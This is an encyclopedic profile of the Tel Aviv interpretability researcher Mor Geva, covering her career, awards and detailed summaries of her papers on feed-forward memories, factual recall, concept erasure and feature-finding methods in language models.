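# Mor Geva: Career, Research and Views on Interpretability

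## Who is Mor Geva, and what posts has she held?

Mor Geva is a computer scientist at Tel Aviv University who studies what happens inside language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. She has been a senior lecturer there since 2023 and leads a research group. Her best-known paper is probably *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021), which argues that one part of a language model works as a memory. She wrote it with Roei Schuster, Jonathan Berant and Omer Levy while she was a doctoral student.

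She publishes as Mor Geva, but her Tel Aviv University staff page lists her as Dr. Mor Pipek, and some biographies call her Mor Geva Pipek.

### The terms her work depends on

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. In *How AI language models 'think'*, an article for the Israeli news site Ynet, Geva gives the example question "Who was the country's first prime minister?" Given those words, a model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

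Geva describes the network as an extremely complex mathematical function with trillions of parameters, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Nobody writes the prime minister's name, or a rule for finding it, into the program. The parameters stay fixed when people use the model, so if it can name the prime minister without looking anything up, the name must be in the parameters somehow. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally while it processes a text, and they change with every question.

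Most language models today are transformers, which are networks built in layers. Each token enters the first layer as a vector, a list of numbers, and each layer adds something to that vector. Within a layer, attention moves information between token positions. In the example, it lets the position of "minister" take in "first" and "prime"; without those words, the question would be about any minister. The feed-forward layer, also called an MLP layer, then processes each position separately. Large models stack many of these pairs of attention and feed-forward layers. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96 layers, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

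Anyone who has the model's files can inspect all of this arithmetic, but that doesn't reveal what the numbers mean. Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour by studying its representations and computations. Geva compares the problem to that of infants, who take in enormous amounts of information every day while nobody can directly observe what they know. Much of the work involves changing something inside the model and watching the output. If researchers find that a region holds a particular kind of knowledge, they can strengthen or erase it. Asking the model to explain itself is easier, but Geva points to research in which such explanations did not always match the computation that produced the answer.

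Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic compared the task to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. They started with transformers of at most two layers and left out the feed-forward layers. Geva and her co-authors had already studied the feed-forward layers in full-sized models. The programming comparison also fits Geva's own history fairly well.

### From bioinformatics to a doctorate

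Geva completed her first degree in 2016, also at Tel Aviv University. The university records it as a degree in computer science and in life science with an emphasis on bioinformatics, which most of her biographies shorten to "bioinformatics". Before she moved into language research, she also worked in the cybersecurity industry, where she analysed attacks on large organisations by following digital evidence and examining previously unseen malicious files. Her Ynet article gives no employer or dates for this work.

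Geva says a fascination with solving mysteries connects these stages. DNA is a long sequence of molecules, and a cyberattack leaves a long trail of events. Both look random at first, and she describes a deep satisfaction when meaning emerges from them. Language models are the most difficult puzzle she has studied.

That story, told in hindsight, is tidier than the one she gave in 2023, before attending the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, where young researchers in mathematics and computer science meet winners of the fields' major prizes. In the forum's podcast interview, *Transparent AI*, she said she had struggled at first to decide what she wanted from a career. Eventually she worried less about where each choice would lead and followed her interests. The two accounts are compatible, since a taste for decoding things could have kept her in genetics or security and doesn't by itself explain why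 she ended up working on language.

Geva did her doctorate on the direct track, which lets students in Israel pursue a PhD without completing a separate master's degree, and finished in 2022. Her adviser was Jonathan Berant, a Tel Aviv professor who works on natural language processing, the branch of computer science concerned with human language.

She did three internships along the way. MIT's *Mor Pipek*, a 2021 profile, lists one at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, and earlier ones at Google AI and Microsoft Media AI. The profile also summarizes her research under the title "Robust and Interpretable Machine Reasoning Over Text". Most of the summary concerns getting models to reason reliably and testing whether they do. The last of its four aims is to study how models reason internally.

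*Mor Geva*, a speaker biography on the conference-talk site Underline, described her as a "researcher" at Ai2 when she was still a doctoral candidate. Later biographies list a postdoctoral post at the same institute, so she seems to have gone from intern to staff there without much of a break, though none of them gives the dates.

### Google, Tel Aviv and Irregular

After her doctorate, Geva did postdoctoral work at Ai2 and at Google, then joined Tel Aviv University in 2023. Her title there is senior lecturer, which in Israel is a research post one step below associate professor and corresponds to an assistant professorship. In the American system, a lecturer is often hired mainly to teach. *Dr. Mor Geva*, a profile on Tel Aviv University's data science site, gives both titles. The difference in convention also explains why her university calls her "Dr." while the University of Cambridge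 announced her as "Prof." when it hosted her talk *Actionable Interpretability for AI Safety* in February 2026.

Her position at Google is less clear, because nearly every biography describes it differently. In 2023 the Heidelberg Laureate Forum introduced her as a "postdoctoral visiting researcher" at Google Research. The data science profile, which is undated but must be from 2023 or later, lists a completed postdoc at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, and a current role as visiting researcher at Google Research. The biography for the Cambridge talk also lists the postdoc at Google DeepMind, followed by a job as a research scientist at Google Research, in the past tense. Google Research's own page, *Mor Geva*, lists eight of her publications but no job title.

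She was probably a postdoctoral researcher at Google until about the time she joined the Tel Aviv faculty, and then kept a second position at Google Research alongside her lectureship. It is unclear whether "visiting researcher" and "research scientist" were two jobs or two descriptions of one. Google Research and Google DeepMind may also refer to the same post. In April 2023 Google moved its Brain team out of Google Research and merged it with DeepMind, so one post could have had both names within a year, though this is a guess about her case.

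There is better evidence for when her work at Google ended. The Cambridge biography described it in the past tense in February 2026. In May 2026, Gal Yona, Geva and Yossi Matias published *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, which argues that models should express uncertainty when they are unsure of an answer. The paper lists Yona and Matias under Google Research, and Geva under Tel Aviv University alone. Academics sometimes leave a second affiliation off a paper, so this would be weak evidence without the biography. Together, the two suggest that she had left Google by early 2026 and continued to write with people who work there.

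Her X profile in June 2026 was consistent with this, listing Google as a past employer and Irregular as a current one. Irregular is an AI security company that builds research platforms for simulating and monitoring attacks that involve AI systems. In June and July 2026, it published assessments of several new models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2, on offensive security (hacking) benchmarks.

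The profile is the only evidence for this move. The February biography doesn't mention Irregular, which would fit a start in the spring of 2026, but speakers' biographies are short and could easily leave out a second job. The profile doesn't imply that she gave up her university post, and the May paper still lists her at Tel Aviv. If she has joined Irregular, she has returned to the industry she worked in before her doctorate, now studying AI models.

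### Awards

Tel Aviv University's list of Geva's awards ends in 2023. The table also includes the MIT programme and her 2024 awards, which appear in the biography for her Cambridge talk.

| Year | Award | What it recognises |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Dan David Prize scholarship | Graduate students in the field of AI |
| 2020 | Deutsch Prize | Excellence in doctoral studies at Tel Aviv's Blavatnik School of Computer Science |
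| 2021 | Séphora Berrebi Scholarship | Students of computer science |
| 2021 | Council for Higher Education scholarship | Outstanding women doctoral students in high-tech fields |
| 2021 | MIT Rising Stars | Early-career researchers in electrical engineering and computer science |
| 2023 | EACL outstanding paper award | A paper on bias in datasets |
| 2024 | EMNLP best paper award | A paper on how models store new information |
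| 2024 | Intel Rising Star Faculty Award | Early-career academics whose research could disrupt the technology industry |
| 2024 | Alon Scholarship | Outstanding new faculty in Israel |

Geva's Dan David award was the scholarship for graduate students. Biographies tend to shorten it to "Dan David Prize", which is also the name of a much larger award for established scholars. Rising Stars is both an honour and a programme that researchers attend, and MIT lists Geva as a 2021 participant.

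Israel's Council for Higher Education gives the Alon award to help universities bring in new academics, as the title of the Technion's *Alon & Maof Fellowships for the Integration of Outstanding Faculty* indicates. Intel (2024) chose eight people that year, most of them in hardware fields such as photonics and chip packaging. Its account of Geva's work focuses on Patchscopes, a method she developed with collaborators at Google Research that uses a model to translate its own internal representations into ordinary language. The company also considered teaching and efforts to bring more women and underrepresented minorities into science and engineering.

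Geva's two paper awards were for work other than the feed-forward memory paper. *Best Paper Awards* (2023), from the conference of the European Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics (EACL), lists *Don't Blame the Annotator: Bias Already Starts in the Annotation Instructions* among ten outstanding papers, a category separate from the two best long papers. Geva wrote it with Mihir Parmar, Swaroop Mishra and Chitta Baral. Researchers had often attributed biases in datasets to the habits of annotators, the people who write or label the examples. The paper traced bias to the instructions that researchers had written for them. It belongs with her work on datasets and has little to do with the inside of language models.

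The EMNLP award, from a leading conference on natural language processing, did go to interpretability work, a paper on which Geva is the third of four authors. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens inside a model while it is learning. In each training step, the model makes a prediction, and the training procedure measures the error and works backwards through the layers to find how each parameter should change. The result is called the gradient. For any one part of a layer, it is a matrix, a table of numbers the same size as the table of parameters it will change, and hardly anyone could make sense of it by looking.

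Katz and colleagues proved that this gradient matrix, despite its size, is a sum of only a few terms, each combining a vector that entered the layer in the forward pass with an error vector from the backward pass. Researchers could already interpret a single vector by checking which tokens it makes more or less likely, a technique called vocabulary projection. Katz and colleagues applied it to the vectors that make up the gradient. This let them see, as a list of tokens, what a training step was about to write into the network, and study how the feed-forward layers take in new information.

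## How did she move from question answering to the inside of language models?

Early in her doctorate, Geva questioned the datasets used to test language models. In the late 2010s, researchers usually tested whether a model understood language by asking it thousands of questions and counting the right answers. Crowd workers wrote the questions, and a few of them often wrote most of a dataset. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) asked whether models were learning the task or just the habits of these annotators.

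They tested BERT, a Google language model that was then close to the state of the art, on three datasets. First they added a code to each example identifying who wrote it. Accuracy rose on all three datasets, including from 52.2% to 56.4% on the science questions in OpenBookQA, although who wrote a question should not affect its answer. Then they trained BERT to identify the writer from the text alone. On CommonsenseQA, it recognised the five most productive annotators with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91, where 1 means no missed questions and no false attributions. On MNLI, which has about 400,000 examples by 380 people, the scores stayed below 0.5.

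The third experiment tested BERT on questions by people who had written none of its training questions. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell by up to 23 percentage points compared with a random split of the same size. To check whether some people simply write harder questions, the researchers moved a small share of each of the most productive annotators' questions from the test set into the training set. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which difficulty alone can't explain. It hardly changed on MNLI, so the problem seems to be worst in small datasets written by few people. The paper recommends that different people write the training and test questions.

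In *Injecting Numerical Reasoning Skills into Language Models*, Geva, Gupta and Berant (2020) turned to arithmetic. The DROP benchmark asks questions about a passage, such as how many years separate the founding of two art galleries. Existing systems used special modules that could only count to nine, or add and subtract two or three numbers. The new model, GenBERT, did the arithmetic inside the network without such modules. Trained on DROP alone, it scored 49.3 F1 (a measure of overlap with the correct answer), roughly 20 points below earlier models. They then generated extra training data by computer, including sums such as 3 + 4 + 11 = 18 and short artificial stories about quantities. With this data, GenBERT reached 72.3, level with the best models of its size.

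It is less certain how general the new skill was. *Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Module Networks for Numerical Reasoning* (2021) pointed out that the artificial stories covered the same two subjects as DROP, American football and history, with similar words and numbers of similar size. Some of the gain may come from that resemblance.

In *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (2021), Geva, Khashabi and colleagues applied the lesson about annotators to a new benchmark, StrategyQA. Answering the title question requires finding out when Aristotle lived and when the laptop appeared, then comparing the dates, but the question doesn't mention these steps. Earlier multi-step questions tended to spell them out, as in "Was Aristotle alive when the laptop was invented?" The team gave each crowd worker a single Wikipedia term to inspire a question, limited how many questions one person could write, and rejected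 any that a group of existing models found too easy. The team kept training some of those models on the new questions, so a formula that worked once soon stopped working. This produced 2,780 yes-or-no questions, each with its reasoning steps and supporting Wikipedia paragraphs. People answered 87% of them correctly, while the best model the team tried answered about 66% correctly and guessing would get about half right.

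The paper also notes that a correct answer, even one drawn from relevant text, doesn't prove that a model reasoned properly. A careful dataset can rule out some shortcuts, but it still tests only the model's behavior. Geva later made much the same point when she compared models with infants. The limits of such tests probably helped push her towards interpretability. She was doing both kinds of work at once, though, since her paper on feed-forward layers went online in December 2020, a month before StrategyQA.

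An April 2021 paper combined question answering with the study of models' internals. In *What's in Your Head?*, Geva, Katz and colleagues (2021) studied models with several output heads, small networks that each turn the same internal representation into a different kind of answer. While one head produced the result of a calculation, the researchers looked at what an unused head would have produced. A head trained to copy answers out of a passage picked out the numbers used in the calculation, though nobody had trained it to do that. Its output gave a partial view of how the model had reached its answer.

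### What feed-forward layers store

Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, but in 2020 most research on transformers was about attention. Geva, Schuster and colleagues set out to find what the feed-forward layers do in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Leaving out some minor terms, they wrote the layer as

FF(x) = f(xKᵀ)V

where x is the vector at one token position, and K and V are two tables of parameters with the same number of rows. Each row of K is a key, and the matching row of V is its value. The layer multiplies x by each key, which gives one number per key, and the function f adjusts these numbers. The common choice ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero. The results are the coefficients. The layer's output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its coefficient.

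Suppose x = (1, 2) and the layer has two keys, (2, 1) and (1, −1). The first key gives 1×2 + 2×1 = 4. The second gives 1×1 + 2×(−1) = −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The coefficients are 4 and 0, so the output is four times the first value. In the paper's illustration, one key responds to text that describes a period of time and ends in "a", and its value favours the word "while".

According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), the transformer's inventors had already pointed out the resemblance to a memory. Geva and her co-authors went further by trying to find out what the memories contain.

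Geva and her colleagues examined a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 keys in each layer. They picked ten keys per layer at random, 160 in total. For each key, they ran every training sentence through the model, cut off after the first word, then after the second, and so on, and kept the 25 fragments that produced the highest coefficients. Graduate students in natural language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25.

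The students found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the fragments fitted some pattern. One key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", whether the subject was sport or the German military. One in the last layer responded to fragments about television shows that had no wording in common. Layers 1 to 9 mostly picked up surface patterns such as a shared last word, while layers 10 to 16 mostly picked up topics and meanings. This is good evidence that keys detect patterns, but only one student judged each key, and the 25 strongest triggers reveal little about what a key does when it responds more weakly.

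The evidence about values is weaker. The researchers converted each value into a ranking of tokens and compared the top one with the token that followed the text activating the key most strongly. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers. In later layers they matched up to 3.5% of the time, which is low but thousands of times the 0.0004% expected by chance.

Each layer blended many memories, although the word "memory" may also suggest looking up a single item. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's memories. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token differed from the top token of every individual memory in it. Later layers continued to adjust the blended output.

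### Reading the updates as words

Geva's next paper on these layers, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022), centred on converting values into tokens. She wrote it with Caciularu, Kevin Wang and Yoav Goldberg, her co-author on the annotator study. The method, called vocabulary projection, applies the model's last step early. It compares a vector from the middle of the network with a vector for every token in the vocabulary, and the closer the match, the more likely the token.

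The model adds each value, multiplied by its coefficient, to the running vector, so the value's effect on a token's probability is easy to calculate. If v is the value, m its coefficient and e the token's vector, the addition multiplies that probability by exp(e · mv), before the model rescales all the probabilities to add up to one. The factor is about 7.4 when e · mv is 2, and a negative e · mv makes the token less likely.

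The top tokens of one value in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, included "coffee", "tea", "burgers" and "sushi". Annotators could connect only 37% of the top tokens in GPT-2 to some concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. In the Wikipedia model, the figures were 55% and 23%. Geva and her co-authors think these figures are too low, because people find it hard to spot a theme in a list of tokens without context.

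The team then used the readings to change what GPT-2 wrote. In less than five minutes, they searched by hand for values that promoted words such as "safe" and "thank". They then fixed the coefficients of ten of these values at a high level. On 1,225 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, this cut the share of toxic continuations by almost 50%, from 58.5% to 30.8%, but made GPT-2 somewhat worse at predicting text. The method also depended on choosing the values well, since ten that the team chose with an automatic toxicity grader cut toxicity by only 10%.

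They also used the dominant values in each layer to guess when the Wikipedia model's next-token prediction would no longer change. Stopping at that point saved 20% of the computation on average, and the early prediction matched the full model's about 94% of the time.

### How a model recalls a fact

At Google, Geva moved from studying what a model's layers store to studying how a model retrieves a particular fact. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which a model should complete with "Apple". They used about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which the model completed correctly. Geva and Bastings wrote the paper with Katja Filippova and Amir Globerson, who was at both Tel Aviv University and Google.

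The method borrows from genetics, where researchers disable a gene to see what it does. Only attention moves information between positions, so the team stopped the last position, where the prediction forms, from attending to chosen earlier positions in a few neighbouring layers. They did this by setting the attention scores to minus infinity, which makes the attention weights zero. If the probability of the right answer then drops sharply, the blocked connections were carrying essential information.

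Blocking the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60%. Blocking the rest of the prompt, which expresses the relation ("is owned by"), in earlier layers lowered it by 35% to 45%. These results and further tests led to a three-step account.

1. Early feed-forward layers add information about the subject to the vector at its last token. For "Iron Man", vocabulary projection of this vector gives "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". Switching off early feed-forward layers cut the share of such related tokens by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.
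2. Attention carries the relation to the last position.
3. Attention in the upper layers picks out the attribute that fits the relation and brings it to the last position. In GPT-2, attention promoted the right token to the top in 68.2% of prompts, and feed-forward layers did so in 31.3%.

The first step fits the memory account well, but the third complicates it. The researchers found the link between subject and answer in the parameters of an attention head, one of the parallel units that make up attention, in 30% of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J. This means that models also store facts outside their feed-forward layers. Much of this evidence depends on vocabulary projection, which the researchers say is only approximate, especially in early layers.

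In *Patchscopes* (2024), a researcher copies a vector from one prompt into another, at a chosen position and layer, and lets the model continue. The second prompt can be written so that the model describes, in ordinary text, whatever is at that position. Vocabulary projection and attention knockout (the 2023 blocking method) are both special cases of this procedure, and other settings gave better versions of existing methods.

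### Does each neuron hold one memory?

The 2021 paper treats each key and its value as a single memory. Researchers call such a pair a neuron, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) says that most neurons mix several concepts, and it splits a neuron's parameters into parts that each promote one. The 3.6 patterns per key were an early sign of this mixing, although some of those patterns overlapped (one key's two patterns were text ending in "press" and text about the press). The 2022 paper had also warned that values might combine into meanings that none of them has alone.

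This means researchers can't go through a layer neuron by neuron and list what information each one stores. It is much less of a problem for the basic account, in which keys determine which values are added to the layer's output. Neurons may also be nearly as useful to study as newer alternatives such as sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that researchers train to split activations into features. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) makes that comparison in its title.

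Some neurons do look like dedicated memories. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026), Itay Yona, Barzilay, Geva and colleagues searched seven models for "entity cells", neurons that respond consistently to one person, place or organisation. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the candidates for 200 well-known entities were in the first six layers, which fits the early enrichment step from 2023. Reversing and amplifying the activation of one neuron cut the model's recall of facts about Barack Obama from 1.0 to 0.12 on the study's scale, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. This kind of suppression was similarly selective for 131 of the 200 entities. The causal evidence was weaker in the other six models.

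Where a model stores facts also seems to depend on its design. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed the role of early feed-forward layers in GPT-type models but found that attention mattered more in Qwen-type models. Oddly, the clearest entity cells appeared in a Qwen model. One guess is that these neurons identify the subject and attention supplies the fact.

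Geva still uses the memory comparison in her Ynet article, where she says that certain parameters work as a kind of memory from which the model retrieves information, much like a dictionary definition. Her claim about "certain parameters" is more modest than the title of the 2021 paper.

### Recall with reasoning

The work up to 2023 looked at how a model recalls a fact while producing a single token. Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, including Geva, 2026) found that this helps even with simple factual questions that don't need to be worked out in steps. The team tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off, sampling up to 100 answers per question. With reasoning on, all three models produced correct answers to more questions, in some cases nearly twice as many. Those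 facts must already have been in the parameters, but the models could rarely recall them without reasoning.

The team tested two explanations on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One is that extra tokens let the model do more computation, regardless of their content. To test this, the researchers replaced the reasoning with the phrase "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy was still higher than with no reasoning, rising from 20.6% to 26.2% on the SimpleQA-Verified benchmark and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Using the phrase only once helped less. Accuracy fell again when the filler was very long, and no amount of filler matched real reasoning.

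The other explanation is that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to reach, which the researchers call factual priming. For example, Gemini got the name of the tenth king of Nepal wrong without reasoning, but got it right when it reasoned by listing the kings. The researchers extracted the facts from such reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit, while meaningless filler of similar length did considerably worse.

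The recalled facts can also be false. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of final answers were right when all the facts in the reasoning were correct, but only 26.4% when at least one was wrong. Harder questions probably produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the team compared attempts at the same question. In a simulation, keeping only attempts with correct facts raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%. This method requires checking the facts first, which the team did using a model with web search.

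Two other papers from early 2026 report findings consistent with this. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found that thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't state directly, but at most 20% of those it hadn't stored. Gekhman is also an author of that paper, so its evidence is not entirely independent. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that models don't reason as well as they could when recalling facts, and that further training can improve this.

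## What does her Tel Aviv group work on, and with whom?

In an online talk for the University of Cambridge in February 2026, Geva presented three projects. One removes chosen knowledge from a model's parameters, another maps a model's activations so that researchers can find and change what they represent, and the third tests language models for a property that some theories associate with consciousness. Her abstract links all three to the question of how interpretability can improve AI safety, now and in the long term, though the consciousness project has the least obvious practical use.

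A few co-authors appear again and again on the papers from Tel Aviv, which don't say who is a student of hers.

| Co-author | Main work with Geva |
|---|---|
| Yoav Gur-Arieh | Concept erasure, automatic descriptions of features |
| Clara Haya Suslik | Concept erasure |
| Or David Shafran | Splitting activations into features, concept erasure |
| Asaf Avrahamy | Splitting neurons into features |
| Amit Elhelo | The functions of attention heads |
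| Daniela Gottesman | Tracing knowledge to training data |
| Ori Yoran | Training data, monitoring groups of AI agents |
| Noam Steinmetz Yalon | Beliefs and self-monitoring in language models |

Her collaborators elsewhere include Atticus Geiger of the interpretability company Goodfire, who works on ways to split activations, and Marius Mosbach of Mila and McGill University in Montreal, who worked on the training data project. Sohee Yang led two papers with her on how models reason.

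### Erasing a concept

A chatbot for children shouldn't discuss guns, and a company may need to remove copyrighted material from a model. Most unlearning methods, which aim to remove such knowledge, train the model further until it stops answering questions about the topic. Researchers usually check the result by asking it questions.

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, looked at the parameters instead. Using vocabulary projection, they found hundreds of "concept vectors" in two open models. Each is a parameter vector that encodes one concrete concept. They published these as a benchmark, ConceptVectors. Existing unlearning methods hardly changed the vectors and mostly suppressed the knowledge while the model was running, so an attacker could still recover it. Directly disabling the vectors removed the knowledge and made such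 attacks less effective.

This works when a vector is devoted to one concept, but most vectors mix several. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, therefore split the vectors before editing them. Their method, PISCES, uses a sparse autoencoder to rewrite each feed-forward value v as a sum of features:

v ≈ m₁w₁ + m₂w₂ + m₃w₃ + …

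Each w is a feature's direction and each m is the amount of that feature in the value. To erase Harry Potter, the researchers look for features whose vocabulary projections are mostly Harry Potter words, and check the list by hand. They find the values that contain a lot of these features, replace the relevant m with a negative number, and put the rebuilt value back into the model. They leave the other values alone because rebuilding a value is never exact, and the small errors add up.

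They tested PISCES on 11 concepts in Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). Accuracy on questions about the erased concept fell to 14.3% of its original level in Gemma and 7.7% in Llama, only slightly lower than the 15% and 8.3% reached by the best rival methods. PISCES preserved related knowledge much better. With PISCES, Gemma kept 84.1% of its accuracy on neighbouring topics, such as other fantasy series, compared with 53.9% with ELM, the rival that erased almost as much.

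In the hardest test, relearning, the team trained each edited model on text about the erased concept, after removing passages that contained the test answers. A model that then answered correctly must have kept the knowledge in some form. After PISCES, accuracy returned to 51.5% of the original level in Gemma and 65.4% in Llama. In Llama, it returned to at least 93% after every other method. According to the published abstract, PISCES outperformed other methods by up to 31% in specificity (sparing other knowledge) and up to 41% in robustness. An earlier version of the paper gave 38% for robustness.

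PISCES can only erase what the sparse autoencoder has captured. It worked well for golf and baseball, which had clear features, and less well for uranium, which didn't. The test questions also asked the model to write out an answer, so they could miss knowledge it may still be able to use to pick the answer from a list. Suslik, Shafran and Geva later found that PISCES did poorly on multiple-choice questions and left it out of their main comparison.

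In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) argue that earlier methods failed partly because they edited only the feed-forward layers. Models also store knowledge in token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. For example, the embedding for "Hogwarts" carries information about Harry Potter.

Their method, EMBER, collects the tokens in 300 sentences about the concept and 300 unrelated ones, and splits their embeddings into features that each belong to a small group of tokens. It keeps the features that are much stronger in the concept's tokens, after a language model has checked them. Then it subtracts those features from each affected embedding e:

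e ← e − δ(y₁z₁ + y₂z₂ + …)

Here each z is a concept feature, y is the amount of that feature in the embedding, and δ sets the strength of the edit. A δ of 1 removes exactly the amount found, although a larger δ often worked better. The edit leaves the rest of the embedding unchanged, so a word can keep its other meanings. After the team erased Harry Potter from Gemma, the model still answered correctly about Prince Harry but didn't identify the wizard.

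EMBER is added to other methods for removing knowledge from a model, and its main benefit is making that knowledge harder to relearn. The team tested it on 18 concepts with four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%. After relearning, Llama's accuracy was 70% with an older method called RMU and 76% with another called CRISP. Adding EMBER reduced these figures to 47% and 52%. When the team combined EMBER with its own edit of the feed-forward layers, accuracy after relearning was 35%. Before relearning, this combination was slightly less effective than RMU, leaving accuracy at 29.1% compared with 22.8%.

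But the same combination also lowered Llama's accuracy on similar topics from 92.4% to 76.4%. Llama also stopped handling some words properly. After the team erased Valentine's Day, it could still describe the scent of a rose, but it fell into a repetitive loop when asked for a romantic film. In Ynet, Geva says that her lab's technique can remove specific knowledge with minimal impact on a model's other abilities. That fairly describes the results on general knowledge tests, but both methods did noticeable damage close to the erased concept.

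EMBER edits only English tokens, so a user might still reach the concept in another language. In models like Gemma, which use the same table of vectors for reading and writing tokens, someone with access to the model's files could also undo the edit by copying the untouched output vectors back to the input. Neither PISCES nor EMBER has results on a model with more than 8 billion parameters, while Geva describes today's systems as having trillions.

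### Looking for better features

Both erasure methods depend on splitting a vector into meaningful parts. Sparse autoencoders are the usual tool for this, but they learn features from scratch, without linking them to the parts of the model that produce them. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) instead looked for groups of neurons that activate together.

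They recorded the feed-forward activations for many tokens in a table A, with one row per neuron and one column per token, and approximated it as a product of two smaller tables:

A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a feature, made up of a small group of neurons. Y gives the amount of each feature in each token. The numbers in Y can't be negative, so the method can only build an activation by adding features, which tends to make the features easier to interpret. The method is called semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation ("semi" because Z may contain negative numbers). Researchers can use Y to find which tokens a feature came from and Z to find which neurons form it.

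The team compared features by amplifying them one at a time while a model continued the words "I think that". GPT-4o-mini then graded how clearly the text expressed the feature's concept and how fluent it was. Matrix factorisation scored higher than sparse autoencoders in every layer tested. It often matched or beat directions computed from labelled examples, a method with the advantage that the concept is specified beforehand.

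In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the neurons shared by all the features for days of the week made every day's name more likely. Amplifying the neurons found only in the Sunday feature made "Sunday" more likely and the other six days less likely. So the model seems to build "Sunday" by combining a general group of neurons for days with a smaller group for that day.

The steering test used 100 features per layer, and no experiment in the paper used more than 500, far fewer than public sparse autoencoders have. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, says that this kind of factorisation can compete with sparse autoencoders in small tests, but that systematic large-scale comparisons are still limited.

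Shafran's next project questioned whether a concept should be a single direction at all. Some concepts, such as emotions, seem to occupy a whole area of activation space. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divided that space into as many as 32,000 regions, and described each activation x by its region and its position there:

x ≈ μ + Wz

μ is the centre of the region, W contains ten directions in which activations in that region tend to vary, and z is the position along them. One region in Llama, for example, contained uses of the word "National". Its directions separated sports leagues from historic registers and political committees.

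This is the local-geometry method from the Cambridge talk, and it is good at finding where a model represents something. In one benchmark, researchers try to change a single fact, such as a place's continent, by changing part of the activation. On that task in Gemma, the regions scored 85.7, compared with 71.7 for a sparse autoencoder and 84.2 for DAS, a leading method trained on labelled examples. But DAS scored much higher, 92.0 against 80.2, at finding how a model tracks the right option in a multiple-choice question.

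Steering Gemma by moving activations towards a region's centre had a median score roughly twice that of steering with sparse autoencoders. In Llama the score was about a third higher, except at one layer. Telling the model in the prompt which concept to discuss worked better than either method. The regions may still be useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to ask about, since finding them needs no labels.

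The methods based on factorisation and regions both require running large amounts of text through a model. ROTATE, a method by Avrahamy and colleagues, avoids this by using only a neuron's parameters. It relies on kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a neuron strongly affects a few tokens and barely affects the rest. The typical concept vector in the ConceptVectors benchmark had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons in one of the benchmark's two models and 95% in the other. High kurtosis therefore seems to indicate that a vector represents one concept.

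ROTATE rotates a neuron's vector to find a direction with higher kurtosis, with a penalty for moving too far from the start. It records the resulting direction as one part of the neuron, hides the tokens most responsible, and starts again. The team ran this 50 times for each vector. Removing one part cut the neuron's promotion of that part's tokens by 87% to 90%, while removing a different part slightly increased it. This is strong evidence that the parts are separate, though the team tested only randomly chosen neurons in two layers each of Gemma and Llama.

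Amit Elhelo and Geva did similar work on attention in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from Their Parameters* (2025). Without running the models, they estimated which heads carry out a given operation. Their estimates for 20 operations in six models matched what the heads did when the models ran. They also found heads that earlier studies of the same operations had missed.

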